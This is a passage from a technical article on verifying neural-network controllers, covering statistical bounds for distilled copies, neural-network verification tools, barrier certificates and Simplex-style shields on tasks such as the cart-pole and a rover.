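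Bounding the difference in actions is usually more cautious than bounding the difference in trajectories. Suppose each action moves a position x, the copy always moves it by 0.10, and the network alternates between 0.12 and 0.08. The two trajectories are never more than 0.02 apart, so the trajectory bound widens each set by 0.02. The actions also differ by 0.02, but the action bound has to allow for an error in the same direction at every step, so after 20 steps its sets extend 0.4 too far on each side.

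The action version would be of little use for a tree that chooses between a few fixed actions. On the cart-pole, two actions are either the same or differ by the full difference between a left and a right push. A verifier that has to allow both pushes at every step can prove almost nothing.

### Copies that are easier to verify

Widening helps only if the copy's reachable sets are small to begin with. To keep them small, Geng and colleagues train the copies with *verification-aware distillation*, a method that Fan, Huang and colleagues introduced in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*. It trains a network to imitate another while keeping its *Lipschitz constant* low. This is the smallest number L for which

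‖π(x) − π(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for all states x and x′. It limits how steeply the action can change from one state to another. With L = 10, two states that are 0.01 apart receive actions that differ by at most 0.1.

A low Lipschitz constant L tightens the reachable sets for two reasons. First, a steep policy may choose very different actions within one set of states, which spreads the next set further. Second, the verifier's error depends on L. The tool ReachNN replaces the network with a polynomial on each box of states and compares the two on a grid of points. Its error bound is the largest difference on the grid plus L times the diagonal of a grid cell. If L falls from 244 to 13, the grid can be about 19 times coarser without increasing the L term. With three state variables, the coarser grid has about 6,500 times fewer points.

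Training has to reduce both the imitation error and the Lipschitz constant, but a change that lowers one may raise the other. At each update, the program computes the direction that would reduce each of them fastest. If the two directions roughly agree, it takes a step in a direction between them. If they conflict, it removes the part of the imitation step that would raise the Lipschitz constant. Once the imitation error is below a set tolerance, the program prioritizes reducing the Lipschitz constant.

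Fan and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to drive through a corridor and around an obstacle in 40 steps:

| Upper bound on Lipschitz constant | Result with ReachNN | Computing time |
|---:|---|---:|
| 244.3 (original network) | Undecided, stopped at step 15 | 13 hours |
| 100.0 | Undecided, stopped at step 34 | 3.8 hours |
| 13.1 | Proved for all 40 steps | 1.3 hours |

In simulation, all three networks appeared to meet the requirement. The smoothest one turned more slowly and passed closer to the obstacle, but it was the only one whose reachable sets stayed small enough for a proof. The method does not help every tool equally, and with Verisig the result was still undecided after 18 steps even for the smoothest network.

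The proof holds for every start in the given set, but it covers the retrained network and not the original. That is enough for Fan and colleagues, who intend the retrained network to control the car. Geng and colleagues keep the original in control, so they also have to measure the gap between the original and the copy. A smoother copy may follow the original less closely, so they balance smoothness against accuracy. If the gap is too large, they split the region of starts and train a more accurate copy for each part. If the gap is acceptable but the proof still fails, they require a lower Lipschitz constant.

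### Results on three tasks

The tasks were an inverted pendulum, the mountain car and the cart-pole, which had to be in a goal region after 30, 60 and 20 steps respectively. Geng and colleagues divided the pendulum's starting states into 64 regions and sampled 60 runs in each. With α = 0.05, r is 58, so the bound in each region was the third largest gap. They then divided the starting states into 40,000 small cells and computed a verdict for each. To check the verdicts, they simulated ten runs of the network from every cell and counted the cell as safe if all ten reached the goal. They handled the other two tasks in a similar way.

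The table gives the share of safe cells that each method recognised, using several copies per task. "Conformal prediction alone" applies the statistics to the network's runs, without a copy. In the noise tests, the researchers added random errors to the state before generating the image from it.

| | Pendulum | Mountain car | Cart-pole |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conformal prediction alone | 65.6% | 46.9% | 67.0% |
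| Trajectory version | 79.4% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Trajectory version, low noise | 67.3% | 68.0% | 71.1% |
| Trajectory version, high noise | 52.7% | 41.9% | 62.5% |
| Action version | 40.5% | 26.6% | 72.4% |
| Action version, low noise | 36.8% | 15.6% | 67.2% |
| Action version, high noise | 19.2% | 6.6% | 60.4% |

The trajectory version did best on all three tasks. Using several copies mattered most for the action version, which recognised only 6% of the safe pendulum cells with a single copy. With noise, the methods recognised fewer safe cells, but the share of wrong "safe" verdicts hardly rose and stayed below 2.5% throughout.

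Without the copy, conformal prediction could still certify a whole region, since 59 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of starts fail. But a partly unsafe region would not pass. The copy's reachable sets show where the safe part of a region ends, so 60 sampled runs of the network are enough to judge 625 cells separately.

### What the 95% refers to

The network with a faulty strip shows how limited the guarantee is. It fails from the 1.25% of starts in the strip, although its copy is safe. From all other starts, the two behave identically, so the gap is zero. With 99 random starts, the 95th smallest gap is zero unless at least five starts fall in the strip, which has a probability of 0.8%. So in more than 99% of cases, the procedure does not widen the copy's sets and certifies the network as safe at the 95% level. This result is correct for a random start, because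 98.75% of starts are safe, but not for all starts.

The main theorem of *Bridging Dimensions* makes the stronger claim that, with probability at least 1 − α, the widened sets contain the network's entire reachable set. However, the proof considers one random start and then extends the result to all starts. Up to 5% of starts may lead to runs that leave the widened sets, and those runs are also part of the reachable set. The experiment is consistent with the weaker reading. On the mountain car, about 2% of the cells that the trajectory version declared safe contained a failing run, and ten simulations per cell may have missed others.

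Even for random starts, the 95% is an average in several respects:

- It is an average over each region, so the missed starts may cluster. In the pendulum task, 5% of a region is about 31 of its 625 cells, and the bound could fail throughout all 31.
- It is also an average over the possible samples of 60 runs. An unlucky sample gives a bound that is too small, and there is about a 5% chance that the bound covers less than 90% of the region's starts.
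- It applies to one region at a time. A claim that holds in all 64 regions at once with 95% probability would have to divide the 5% among them, which requires at least 1,279 runs per region.

The sampled starts came from a uniform distribution, so the guarantee covers a machine whose starts are spread evenly over the region. If the real starts all fall within one tenth of the region, the bound could fail for half of them. Changing the camera or lighting, or retraining the network, also invalidates the measured gaps.

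The program retrains a copy until its measured gap from the network is small enough, so a copy may pass because of a lucky sample. Measuring the gap again on fresh runs after training ends would remove this bias.

To cover every starting point, engineers would need a proven bound on the difference between the copy and the network. Geng and colleagues suggest that solvers that compare two networks might provide one. For image-based control, such a proof would also need a mathematical description of the camera, which their method was designed to avoid needing.

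### Measuring only the part without equations

Two years later, some of the same researchers stopped using a copy. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) considers systems in which one network estimates the position from an image and a separate, small controller acts on the estimate. A verifier can analyse the controller directly, so the only unknown is the error of the estimate.

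That error depends strongly on where the system is. On the mountain car with blurred images, the estimates were much worse in some positions than in others. The researchers therefore divided the positions into regions, recorded the largest error in each region on every sampled run, and used the rank rule to find a bound η_i for each region i. The verifier then computes the reachable sets, assuming the estimation error is at most η_i when the car is in region i.

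This time the evidence supports the theorem, which states that with probability at least 1 − α, a run stays within the reachable sets at every step. The start and the image errors are assumed to be drawn at random from the same distribution as in the sampled runs. The researchers divide α among the regions so that the regions' failure probabilities sum to at most α.

With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% smaller in total than those from the best competing method, which bounds the error separately for each time step. The error bounds held throughout 95.2% of 2,000 test runs, against a target of 95%. But verification took 256 hours instead of 48, because a reachable set that overlaps several regions has to be split. The method also requires a system with a separate perception network, whereas the networks in the 2023 work map images directly to actions.

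Other recent work applies conformal prediction to the controller's own runs. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) certifies networks that have to avoid obstacles and reach a target. It uses 1,000 simulated runs per task for a confidence level of 99.9%, only one more than the minimum under the rank rule.

The distribution of starting states is a harder problem, because a machine rarely operates under exactly the conditions of its tests. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) estimates a model of the system from recorded runs and calibrates only the model's error. A new controller or a new distribution of starting states affects the bound only through that error. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) includes the error bounds in reinforcement learning, so training favours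 policies whose widened reachable sets are safe. An engineer who can still retrain the policy may prefer this to measuring the gap after training.

### A finite model with a measurable error

Inflating reachable sets requires a dynamics model. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) presents a method that doesn't need one. The method learns a simplified policy together with a finite model of the whole system from runs of the original policy, then bounds the model's error.

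An *encoder* assigns every real state to one of a finite number of cells (512 to 65,536 in the experiments). A learned table of probabilities describes how the system moves from cell to cell under each action. The distilled policy takes only the cell as input, so it can run in both the real system and the finite model. The encoder also copies safety labels such as "unsafe" into the cell's code, so no cell mixes safe and unsafe states.

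A program can then calculate a discounted probability of failure in the finite model, in which a failure at step t counts as γᵗ, where γ is a *discount factor* slightly below 1. The program gives every unsafe cell the value 1 and every other cell the value 0, then repeatedly replaces the value of each safe cell with γ times the average value of the cells that may follow.

How far this figure can be from the truth depends on the *transition loss* L_P. For each state that the distilled policy visits in the real system, one compares the true probabilities of the next cell with those in the model and takes the largest difference for any set of cells. L_P is the average of these differences. Delgrange and colleagues prove that

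average |real value − model value| ≤ γ · L_P / (1 − γ),

where "value" is the discounted probability of failure. Each step can add an error of L_P, and the discounted sum γ + γ² + γ³ + … equals γ/(1 − γ). The bound is therefore a relative of Hε, with γ/(1 − γ) in place of the number of steps. For expected reward, the bound has a similar form and includes a second loss for errors in the predicted reward.

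The bound is based on *bisimulation*. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and rewards, and if every action leads from both to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. If every real state were bisimilar to its cell, calculations in the finite model would be exact. The losses measure how far the model is from that ideal.

The engineer can estimate both losses by running the distilled policy and recording how well the model predicts each step. About 33,400 steps are enough to estimate them within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence.

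### How large the bound becomes

In the 2021 experiments, the measured transition loss was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, improved the training method so that it reduces the losses directly and distils policies up to ten times faster. They report the following results for γ = 0.99. The fourth column multiplies the loss by γ/(1 − γ) = 99:

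| Task | Cells | Transition loss | Bound on the error | Calculated failure value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cart-pole | 512 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
| Mountain car | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.002 |
| Lunar lander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 |

All five bounds are far above 1, so they provide no information about a probability. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the loss would have to be about 0.0001. Measuring it to that precision would take more than 300 million steps.

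The loss is high partly because the cells are coarse. Suppose the system spends four steps in a cell before it moves on. The model receives only the cell as input, not how long the system has been there, so at best it can learn that the system stays with a probability of 75%. But the exact state determines whether the system stays or leaves, so the model is wrong by 0.25 in three of the four steps and by 0.75 in the fourth, an average of 0.375. Smaller cells do not necessarily solve this, because states from one small cell may land in several others.

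A model with very few cells would be easy to get right, but the policy would then have too little information to control the system. The encoder can end up using too few cells by accident during training. In one cart-pole run from 2021, it ended up with only two, and Delgrange and colleagues had to change how they sampled the training data to prevent this.

The finite models are probably much better than the bounds suggest. On the cart-pole, where the expected discounted reward could lie between −50 and 50, the value calculated in the model differed from the average measured in the real system by 3.7. On the lunar lander, the difference was 0.04. But these comparisons rely on averages over test runs, and they concern reward rather than the probability of failure.

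Discounting also makes the failure values lower than the actual failure probabilities. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 200 has a weight of only 0.13. If all cart-pole failures happened around that step, the calculated value of 0.032 would correspond to a failure probability of about 24%.

### Which policy and which starts the bound covers

The bound covers only the distilled policy, as Delgrange and colleagues emphasise. The original network cannot run in the finite model, because it needs the exact state and the model provides only a cell. Measuring the losses on the original's runs would not change this. The 2023 method trains the distilled policy to visit similar states to the original, and the distilled policy's return is close to the original's, but neither similarity bounds how often the original fails. To keep the original network in control, an engineer would still have to bound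 the difference between the two policies, for example by comparing their runs as Geng and colleagues do.

The bound also does not hold for every starting state, because it is an average over the *stationary distribution*, which describes how often the distilled policy visits each state in the long run. Delgrange and colleagues also bound how much the values of two particular states in the same cell can differ. They divide the average bound by each state's share of visits and add the two results. For two states that each account for one in a million visits, the resulting bound is two million times as large as the average one.

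The theory assumes that the system is *ergodic*, meaning its long-run distribution does not depend on where it starts. Training tasks that return to the start after every episode satisfy this assumption, but a machine that wears out or can enter a condition it never leaves does not. The theory also requires bounded rewards and known safety labels for every real state.

Distillation can fail when the original policy is very sensitive to noise, because the distilled policy must treat all states in a cell alike. Delgrange and colleagues found distillation especially laborious for simulated robots, and they regard its failure as a sign that the original policy is not robust.

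## Proving safety of the network itself

The argument for small symbolic models depends on neural networks being hard to verify. When Bastani and colleagues made that argument in 2018, the verification tool Reluplex could take more than an hour to answer a single robustness question. Verification tools have improved a great deal since then.

Checking one decision of a network over a range of inputs is NP-hard, but Devos, Meert and Davis (2021) point out in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* that exact verification of tree ensembles is NP-complete, so it is just as hard in the worst case. A single tree is easier to verify because a verifier can check its leaves one by one.

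### Checking one decision

To check a single decision, the verifier takes a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs and determines whether any input in X gives an output in Y. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead. X contains every sensor reading that noise could produce in that position, and Y contains every output in which "forward" gets the highest score.

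Most controllers use ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum and output it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once we fix which neurons output their sum and which output zero, the network reduces to a linear function, and its safety is easy to check. But a network with 300 such neurons, the size of each ACAS Xu aircraft network, has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex (2017) avoids trying most combinations of active and inactive neurons. It first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the max(0, z) rule. Then it repairs the neurons that break the rule, one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail. Its successor Marabou (2019) computes tighter limits on each neuron's value beforehand and can work on several cases in parallel. Both give exact answers given enough time.

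*Bound propagation* gives up exactness for speed. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons h₁ = max(0, x + 1) and h₂ = max(0, x), and the output y = h₁ − h₂, which must stay below 1.5. Bounding each neuron separately puts h₁ between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1. With only these bounds, y could be as high as 2, so the verifier cannot prove the requirement.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. On this range h₁ equals x + 1, and h₂ is at least αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. Therefore

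y ≤ x + 1 − αx.

With α = 0 this bound still reaches 2. With α = 1 it is exactly 1, and the requirement holds.

The tool α,β-CROWN searches for the best slopes. If the resulting bounds are still too loose to prove safety, it splits a neuron into its two cases, as Reluplex does, and computes new bounds for each. In the example, h₂ is 0 when x is negative and x otherwise, so the bounds are exact after one split. The tool runs these calculations in large batches on graphics processors.

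α,β-CROWN came first in the 2025 edition of an annual contest for such tools, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The benchmarks included image classifiers far larger than a typical controller. When Marzari and colleagues compared tools on reinforcement-learning policies, including ones for the cart-pole and the lunar lander, bound propagation consistently beat exact solvers as the number of questions grew.

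Verifiers can also compute the region of states in which a network makes a forbidden choice. For a network that gives vertical collision-avoidance advice, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to do this. PREMAP, an approximate method, found 91% of the region in 13 seconds. For a cart-pole network, PREMAP found about 75% of the region in 32 seconds.

In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) checked controllers over input ranges much wider than sensor noise would produce. One of the controllers, Pensieve, chooses the picture quality of streamed video. To check that a slight rise in measured network speed never makes it switch to a much lower quality, they gave the verifier two copies of the neural network with slightly different inputs and compared the outputs.

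The tools answered most of these questions when each input variable was limited to the middle 60% to 80% of its range. Over the full range, many questions timed out. A version of Pensieve with 27,142 parameters left about 45% fewer questions unanswered than one with 103,174, although the two earned nearly the same reward. An engineer can therefore get part of the benefit of a symbolic model by training a smaller network, and the proof then applies to the same network that controls the system.

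The checks also found serious faults. In a controller that divides radio capacity among groups of users, changing the inputs by 0.001 raised one group's allocation from 3 to 29 of the 30 units.

### From one decision to a whole run

A network can pass all of these checks and still cause a crash many steps later. To prove that a whole run is safe, the verifier has to compute the sets of states the system can reach, which requires bounds on the network's actions over each set.

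The verifier's bounds quickly become too loose if it keeps only the range of possible actions. Suppose a network with a single neuron pushes a position x towards zero with the action a = −tanh(x), and each step adds a to x. If x starts between −0.5 and 0.5, the action lies between −0.462 and 0.462. A verifier that stores only these limits can't rule out x = 0.5 together with a = +0.462, so its upper bound for the next position is 0.962. In fact the next position is within 0.038 of zero, because the network always pushes x back.

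The remedy is to replace the network with a polynomial and a proven error. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, −tanh(x) differs from −x + x³/3 by at most 0.0042. The next position x + a is therefore x³/3, give or take 0.0042, which is within 0.046 of zero. In general, the verifier finds a polynomial p and a number ε such that

p(x) − ε ≤ π(x) ≤ p(x) + ε

for every state x in the current box, where π is the network. It then computes the next set of states for every action between these limits.

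A proof about the polynomial, itself a symbolic surrogate, also covers the network because the bound ε holds for every state in the box, whereas a distilled tree's fidelity is measured on sampled states. The polynomial is also easier to fit than the tree because it has to match the network only in one box at one step. The verifier computes a new polynomial for the next step.

Three tools find p and prove ε in different ways. A 2019 version of Sherlock fits a polynomial to sampled outputs of a ReLU network, then solves an optimisation problem to find the largest difference between the polynomial and the network. ReachNN, also from 2019, uses a grid of points and the network's Lipschitz constant, as described earlier. It works with many types of neuron, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. POLAR (2022) carries a polynomial and an error interval through the network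 layer by layer, adding a little to the error at each neuron, so it needs no grid over the states.

### How the error grows

Each step adds a new error and also stretches or shrinks the errors from earlier steps. If every step adds at most e and multiplies existing differences by at most L, the total after T steps is at most

e · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = e · (L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

With e = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the total is 0.57 after 20 steps and 11.6 after 50. If the closed loop halves differences at every step (L = 0.5), the total never exceeds 0.02. A controller that shrinks these differences quickly is therefore much easier to verify over a long run.

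In practice e also grows, because a larger set of states is harder to approximate. In the tanh example, doubling the range of x multiplies the error bound by 32. A larger error makes the next set larger, which makes the next polynomial less accurate, so a verifier may work for several steps and then fail abruptly. Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes delays this, as long as the number of boxes stays manageable.

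The network can also be trained to keep the sets small. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, compute the reachable sets with bound propagation during training and penalise the network when the sets are large or overlap an obstacle. In one test, two networks steered a simulated vehicle in almost the same way, but the one trained with the stronger penalty had much tighter proven sets.

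The researchers also trained a much simpler controller, a linear formula plus a constant, to drive the vehicle past two obstacles. It avoided both in sampled runs, but its computed sets overlapped an obstacle, so they could not prove it safe. They did prove a network with three hidden layers safe for all 24 steps. A simpler policy is not always easier to verify, because the size of the sets also depends on how the policy moves the system.

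In another task, the set computed for step 23 lay entirely inside the set for step 22, so the step 22 set is an invariant. Chaudhury and colleagues trained these networks only on the computed sets, without a reward from the environment. Their results therefore do not show that a network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning would be as easy to verify.

### Certificates that are themselves networks

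Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions avoid the accumulation of errors, because their conditions concern each state separately and not a sequence of steps. Finding one by hand is difficult, so researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, describe the usual procedure:

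1. A learner trains the certificate, often together with the policy, on sampled states.
2. A verifier searches for a state in which the certificate breaks one of its conditions.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the training data and tries again.
4. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists, or when time runs out.

Training only has to produce a good candidate, since the proof comes from the verifier. For a barrier certificate B, the hardest condition to check is usually

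∇B(x) · ẋ + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 for every state x with B(x) ≥ 0.

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes under the policy, and ∇B(x) · ẋ is the rate at which B changes as a result. The function α is increasing and zero at zero (it is unrelated to the slopes in α,β-CROWN). The condition lets B fall while it is large but not when it reaches zero, which is the boundary the system must not cross.

The verifier has to check this throughout a region, so the computation required again grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Henzinger and colleagues point out.

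*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed by extending bound propagation to the slope of the certificate network. It also replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation with a proven error bound. All the terms then have linear bounds, which the program checks on small triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. If the bounds on a triangle are too loose to decide the check, the program cuts the triangle in half through its longest edge and checks both halves.

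For one certificate with two layers of 64 neurons, the method took 1.7 seconds, while the general solver dReal took 635. The method also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, on which dReal timed out, in under two and a half minutes. The slowest test took 36 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer and used about three million regions. Kaulen and colleagues mention that a new technique in α,β-CROWN similarly cut the running time for Lyapunov functions by more than half.

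For these *control barrier functions*, the condition that Vertovec and colleagues check requires only that some permitted action keeps the system safe in each state, not that the trained policy chooses that action. To prove the policy safe, an engineer has to put the policy's own action into the condition, so the verifier has to bound two networks at once. The alternative is to correct the policy's action at run time.

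The sizes reached in these studies show how much harder a whole run is than a single decision:

| Study | What the proof covers | Size of network | Extent |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Zangooei and colleagues | One decision, wide input range | 27,142 and 103,174 parameters | Most questions answered at 60–80% of each range |
| Chaudhury and colleagues | Whole run, vehicle with 3 state variables | about 1,200 parameters | 24 steps |
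| Chaudhury and colleagues | Whole run, drone with 6 state variables | about 2,600 parameters | 20 steps (8 seconds) |
| Vertovec and colleagues | Certificate condition | up to 512 neurons | Unlimited time |

The larger version of Pensieve has about 40 times as many parameters as the drone's network. Marzari and colleagues add that proofs about whole runs have no standard benchmarks, so progress is harder to measure than in the single-decision contests.

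### Networks and symbolic copies under the same verifier

Two studies apply predicate abstraction, which groups states by yes-or-no questions, to both networks and their symbolic copies, so the networks and copies can be compared directly. For networks, both studies use the version that Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) developed in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. This method uses Marabou to check the network for one link between groups at a time, and so builds a proof about runs of any length from many checks of single decisions.

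In tests by Jain and colleagues, tree ensembles were usually much faster to verify than the networks they copied. The ensembles also reached the goal about as often and earned similar rewards, except on some of the aircraft-parts logistics problems.

The ensembles also become harder to verify as the tasks grow. Schubert and Höller later timed Jain and colleagues' method again on the same ensembles. With four blocks to stack, each verification took 2 to 7 seconds. With six blocks, it took between 19 seconds and 53 minutes. With eight blocks, the method gave a result for only one of four ensembles and ran out of time or memory on the other three.

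Proving that a copy is safe does not prove that the original network is safe. Jain and colleagues used tree ensembles to copy a robot-control network that could drive the robot into a wall directly in front of it. The tree ensembles were proved safe because they turned the robot in the last step before the wall, which the researchers call a coincidence of training.

The more recent comparison, *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), uses a different kind of copy, called a *formula neural network*. It first turns the state into yes-or-no facts. Each neuron in the next layer combines some of these facts with "and" or "or", for example "the truck is at location 3 and it is empty". The last layer scores each action by adding up the weights of the formulas that are true, and the policy chooses the applicable action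 with the highest score.

The researchers copied 26 networks that stack blocks, transport packages or sort aircraft parts. They trained some copies to choose the same action as the network and others to reproduce its scores for all actions. They also tried two kinds of facts, exact values of variables (such as "x = 3") and conditions from the task's description (such as "y ≤ 5" or "x = y + 1"). They limited each verification to 24 hours.

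| Policy | Reached goal | Failed | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original networks | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Copies of actions, exact values | 81% | 6% | 0 | 7 | 19 |
| Copies of actions, task conditions | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Copies of scores, exact values | 52% | 18% | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| Copies of scores, task conditions | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

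The largest reduction in verification time was from 22,528 seconds for a network to 43 seconds for its symbolic copy, which the verifier proved safe. But copies of scores that used exact values left as many cases undecided as the networks did, even though they were also symbolic. The formulas in these copies contained 65 facts on average, compared with 8 in the copies that used task conditions. Most of the gain came from short formulas, which depended on a good description of the task.

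The number of safe controllers did not rise either. The verifier proved four networks safe, and no group of copies had more than four proved safe. The copies that came closest to that number reached the goal much less often than the networks. When Putrich and colleagues chose the best copy for each task, judging by safety first and success second, they again had four proofs of safety, now with an 82% success rate.

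The researchers used sampling to find failing runs for 18 of the 21 undecided networks, which showed that those networks were unsafe. Only three remained undecided after both proof and testing. The copies' faster verification was still useful, because sampling can never show that a policy is safe. In one transport task, the copy was safe although the network was not.

An "unsafe" verdict in these tasks means that some sequence of chance events leads to failure, however unlikely. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method for networks to account for probabilities, which matters when a requirement permits a small risk.

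The comparison is not entirely even. Putrich and colleagues could choose among up to 12 trained copies per task, but made only one attempt with each original network. But they verified the copies with Z3, a general-purpose solver, and the networks with a specialised one. Neither study tried bound propagation on the networks, so the gap might be smaller with the tools that now win verification competitions.

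### Where a small model still helps

For requirements about single decisions, an engineer should usually check the network directly, because a proof about a copy would not show that the network itself meets the requirement. Tools can now handle networks of the size many control tasks need, at least over moderate ranges of inputs. If too many checks time out, a smaller network is worth trying before a decision tree.

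An engineer can realistically prove a network safe over whole runs when the system has only a few state variables and known equations, and the network can be trained with verification in mind. Symbolic models have a clearer advantage in tasks with discrete choices and very many states, where verifying tree ensembles and short formulas took seconds or minutes and verifying networks often timed out. This advantage matters only if the symbolic model will control the machine or take over from the network when needed.

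Long horizons are difficult for both kinds of policy. The decision trees of König and colleagues were small and exact, yet none was proved safe for 200 steps on the cart-pole. The obstacle was the growing number of reachable sets, which remained when a tree replaced the network. An invariant or a certificate is more promising for such systems, whichever kind of policy is used.

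## Using the small verified policy to guard the network

A shield checks each of the network's actions before it reaches the machine, so only the shield needs a proof. Engineers used this arrangement for ordinary control software long before they applied it to neural networks.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

In the 1990s, many factories kept outdated control programs because a faulty upgrade could stop production. Running the program on several computers and taking a majority vote did not help, because the old computers would outvote an upgraded minority, and a bug installed on a majority would win the vote. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an alternative, the *Simplex architecture*, in which a trusted safety controller serves as a backup for the new program. In a demonstration,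 audience members inserted bugs into a program while it was balancing an inverted pendulum. According to the paper, such changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one they cannot verify. The system runs the fast program, allows it only to rearrange the items, and checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct and usually fast.

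A steering command has no such test of correctness, but a computer can check where the command leads. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) does this with the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe. In one of the paper's examples, a neural network drives a small rover among obstacles, and the backup controller brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the braking distance is v²/(2a), which is 0.2 metres at the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres per second. The rover also needs 0.2 metres of clearance and 0.01 metres for blind spots between the sensors, so at top speed it is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. Before each step, the system simulates the network's command for a tenth of a second. If the rover would leave the recoverable region, the backup takes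 over while the rover can still stop safely.

The backup can be much less capable than the network. Hobbs and colleagues note that in Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. In an artificial pancreas that Phan and colleagues studied, the backup turns off the insulin pump. Nobody can take back insulin once it is delivered, so the backup has to take over before the network overdoses the patient.

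### Turning a copy of the network into a shield

In a Simplex design, engineers usually write the backup controller by hand. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from the network:

1. The engineer chooses a form for the program, such as a linear formula with unknown coefficients.
2. A random search adjusts the coefficients. It runs the program in simulation and rewards it for staying close to the network's actions, with a large penalty for entering an unsafe state.
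3. A sum-of-squares solver looks for a barrier certificate, here a polynomial E that is at most zero in the starting states and positive in the unsafe ones. The states with E ≤ 0 then form an invariant.
4. If the solver finds no such polynomial, the search concentrates on a smaller region around one starting state and tries again. After a success, it picks a start that no invariant covers yet and repeats the procedure until the invariants cover all of them.

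For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the search found the program −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes back harder the further the pendulum leans and the faster it falls. Other systems need several formulas, each with its own invariant. For the Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system with state (x, y), the first formula was 0.39x − 1.41y. Its invariant did not include the starting state (2.249, 2), so the search added a second formula, 0.88x − 2.34y, for the remaining states.

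The program's proof does not cover the network, so Zhu and colleagues use the program as a shield. At every step, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the program's action.

### Why fidelity no longer matters for safety

Suppose the current state is inside the invariant. If the shield accepts the network's action, the next state is also inside, because the shield has checked that it is. If the shield substitutes the program's action, the next state is still inside, because the program's actions always keep the system in the invariant. The system therefore stays forever in the invariant, which contains no unsafe states. This holds for any network, including one whose actions rarely match the program's.

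In the one-variable example, where the tree always moves x by 0.3 toward zero, the whole safe interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is an invariant. When the network with the faulty strip would move x from 0.395 to 0.695, the shield rejects the action and uses the tree's −0.3 instead, so x moves to 0.095 and the fault is harmless. By contrast, a network that always outputs 0 has a fidelity of zero, but x never moves and the shield never intervenes.

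The size of the invariant determines how much freedom the network has. With the smaller invariant from −0.4 to 0.4, the shield would be just as safe, but would also overrule the harmless network that moves from just above 0.10 to just above 0.40. Fidelity can help indirectly, because a program that resembles the network is more likely to have an invariant covering the states the network visits. Zhu and colleagues therefore expect such a program to interrupt the network less often.

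Safety also depends on how accurately the shield predicts the next step. If the real position can differ from the predicted one by up to 0.05, the shield has to reject any network action whose predicted position is more than 0.45 from zero. The tree's proof has to allow for the same error, and here it can, because the tree always moves x to within 0.35 of zero even with the error included. When the engineer has to learn the equations of motion from data, the shield is only as reliable as the learned model.

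Finally, the shield has to be running at every step. To ensure this, Sha says, engineers must verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one always runs on time, and that it keeps working under all the faults the design is supposed to tolerate. Sha also suggests putting the simple controller on its own chip, where errors in the operating system cannot reach it.

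### Failures and interventions in fifteen tasks

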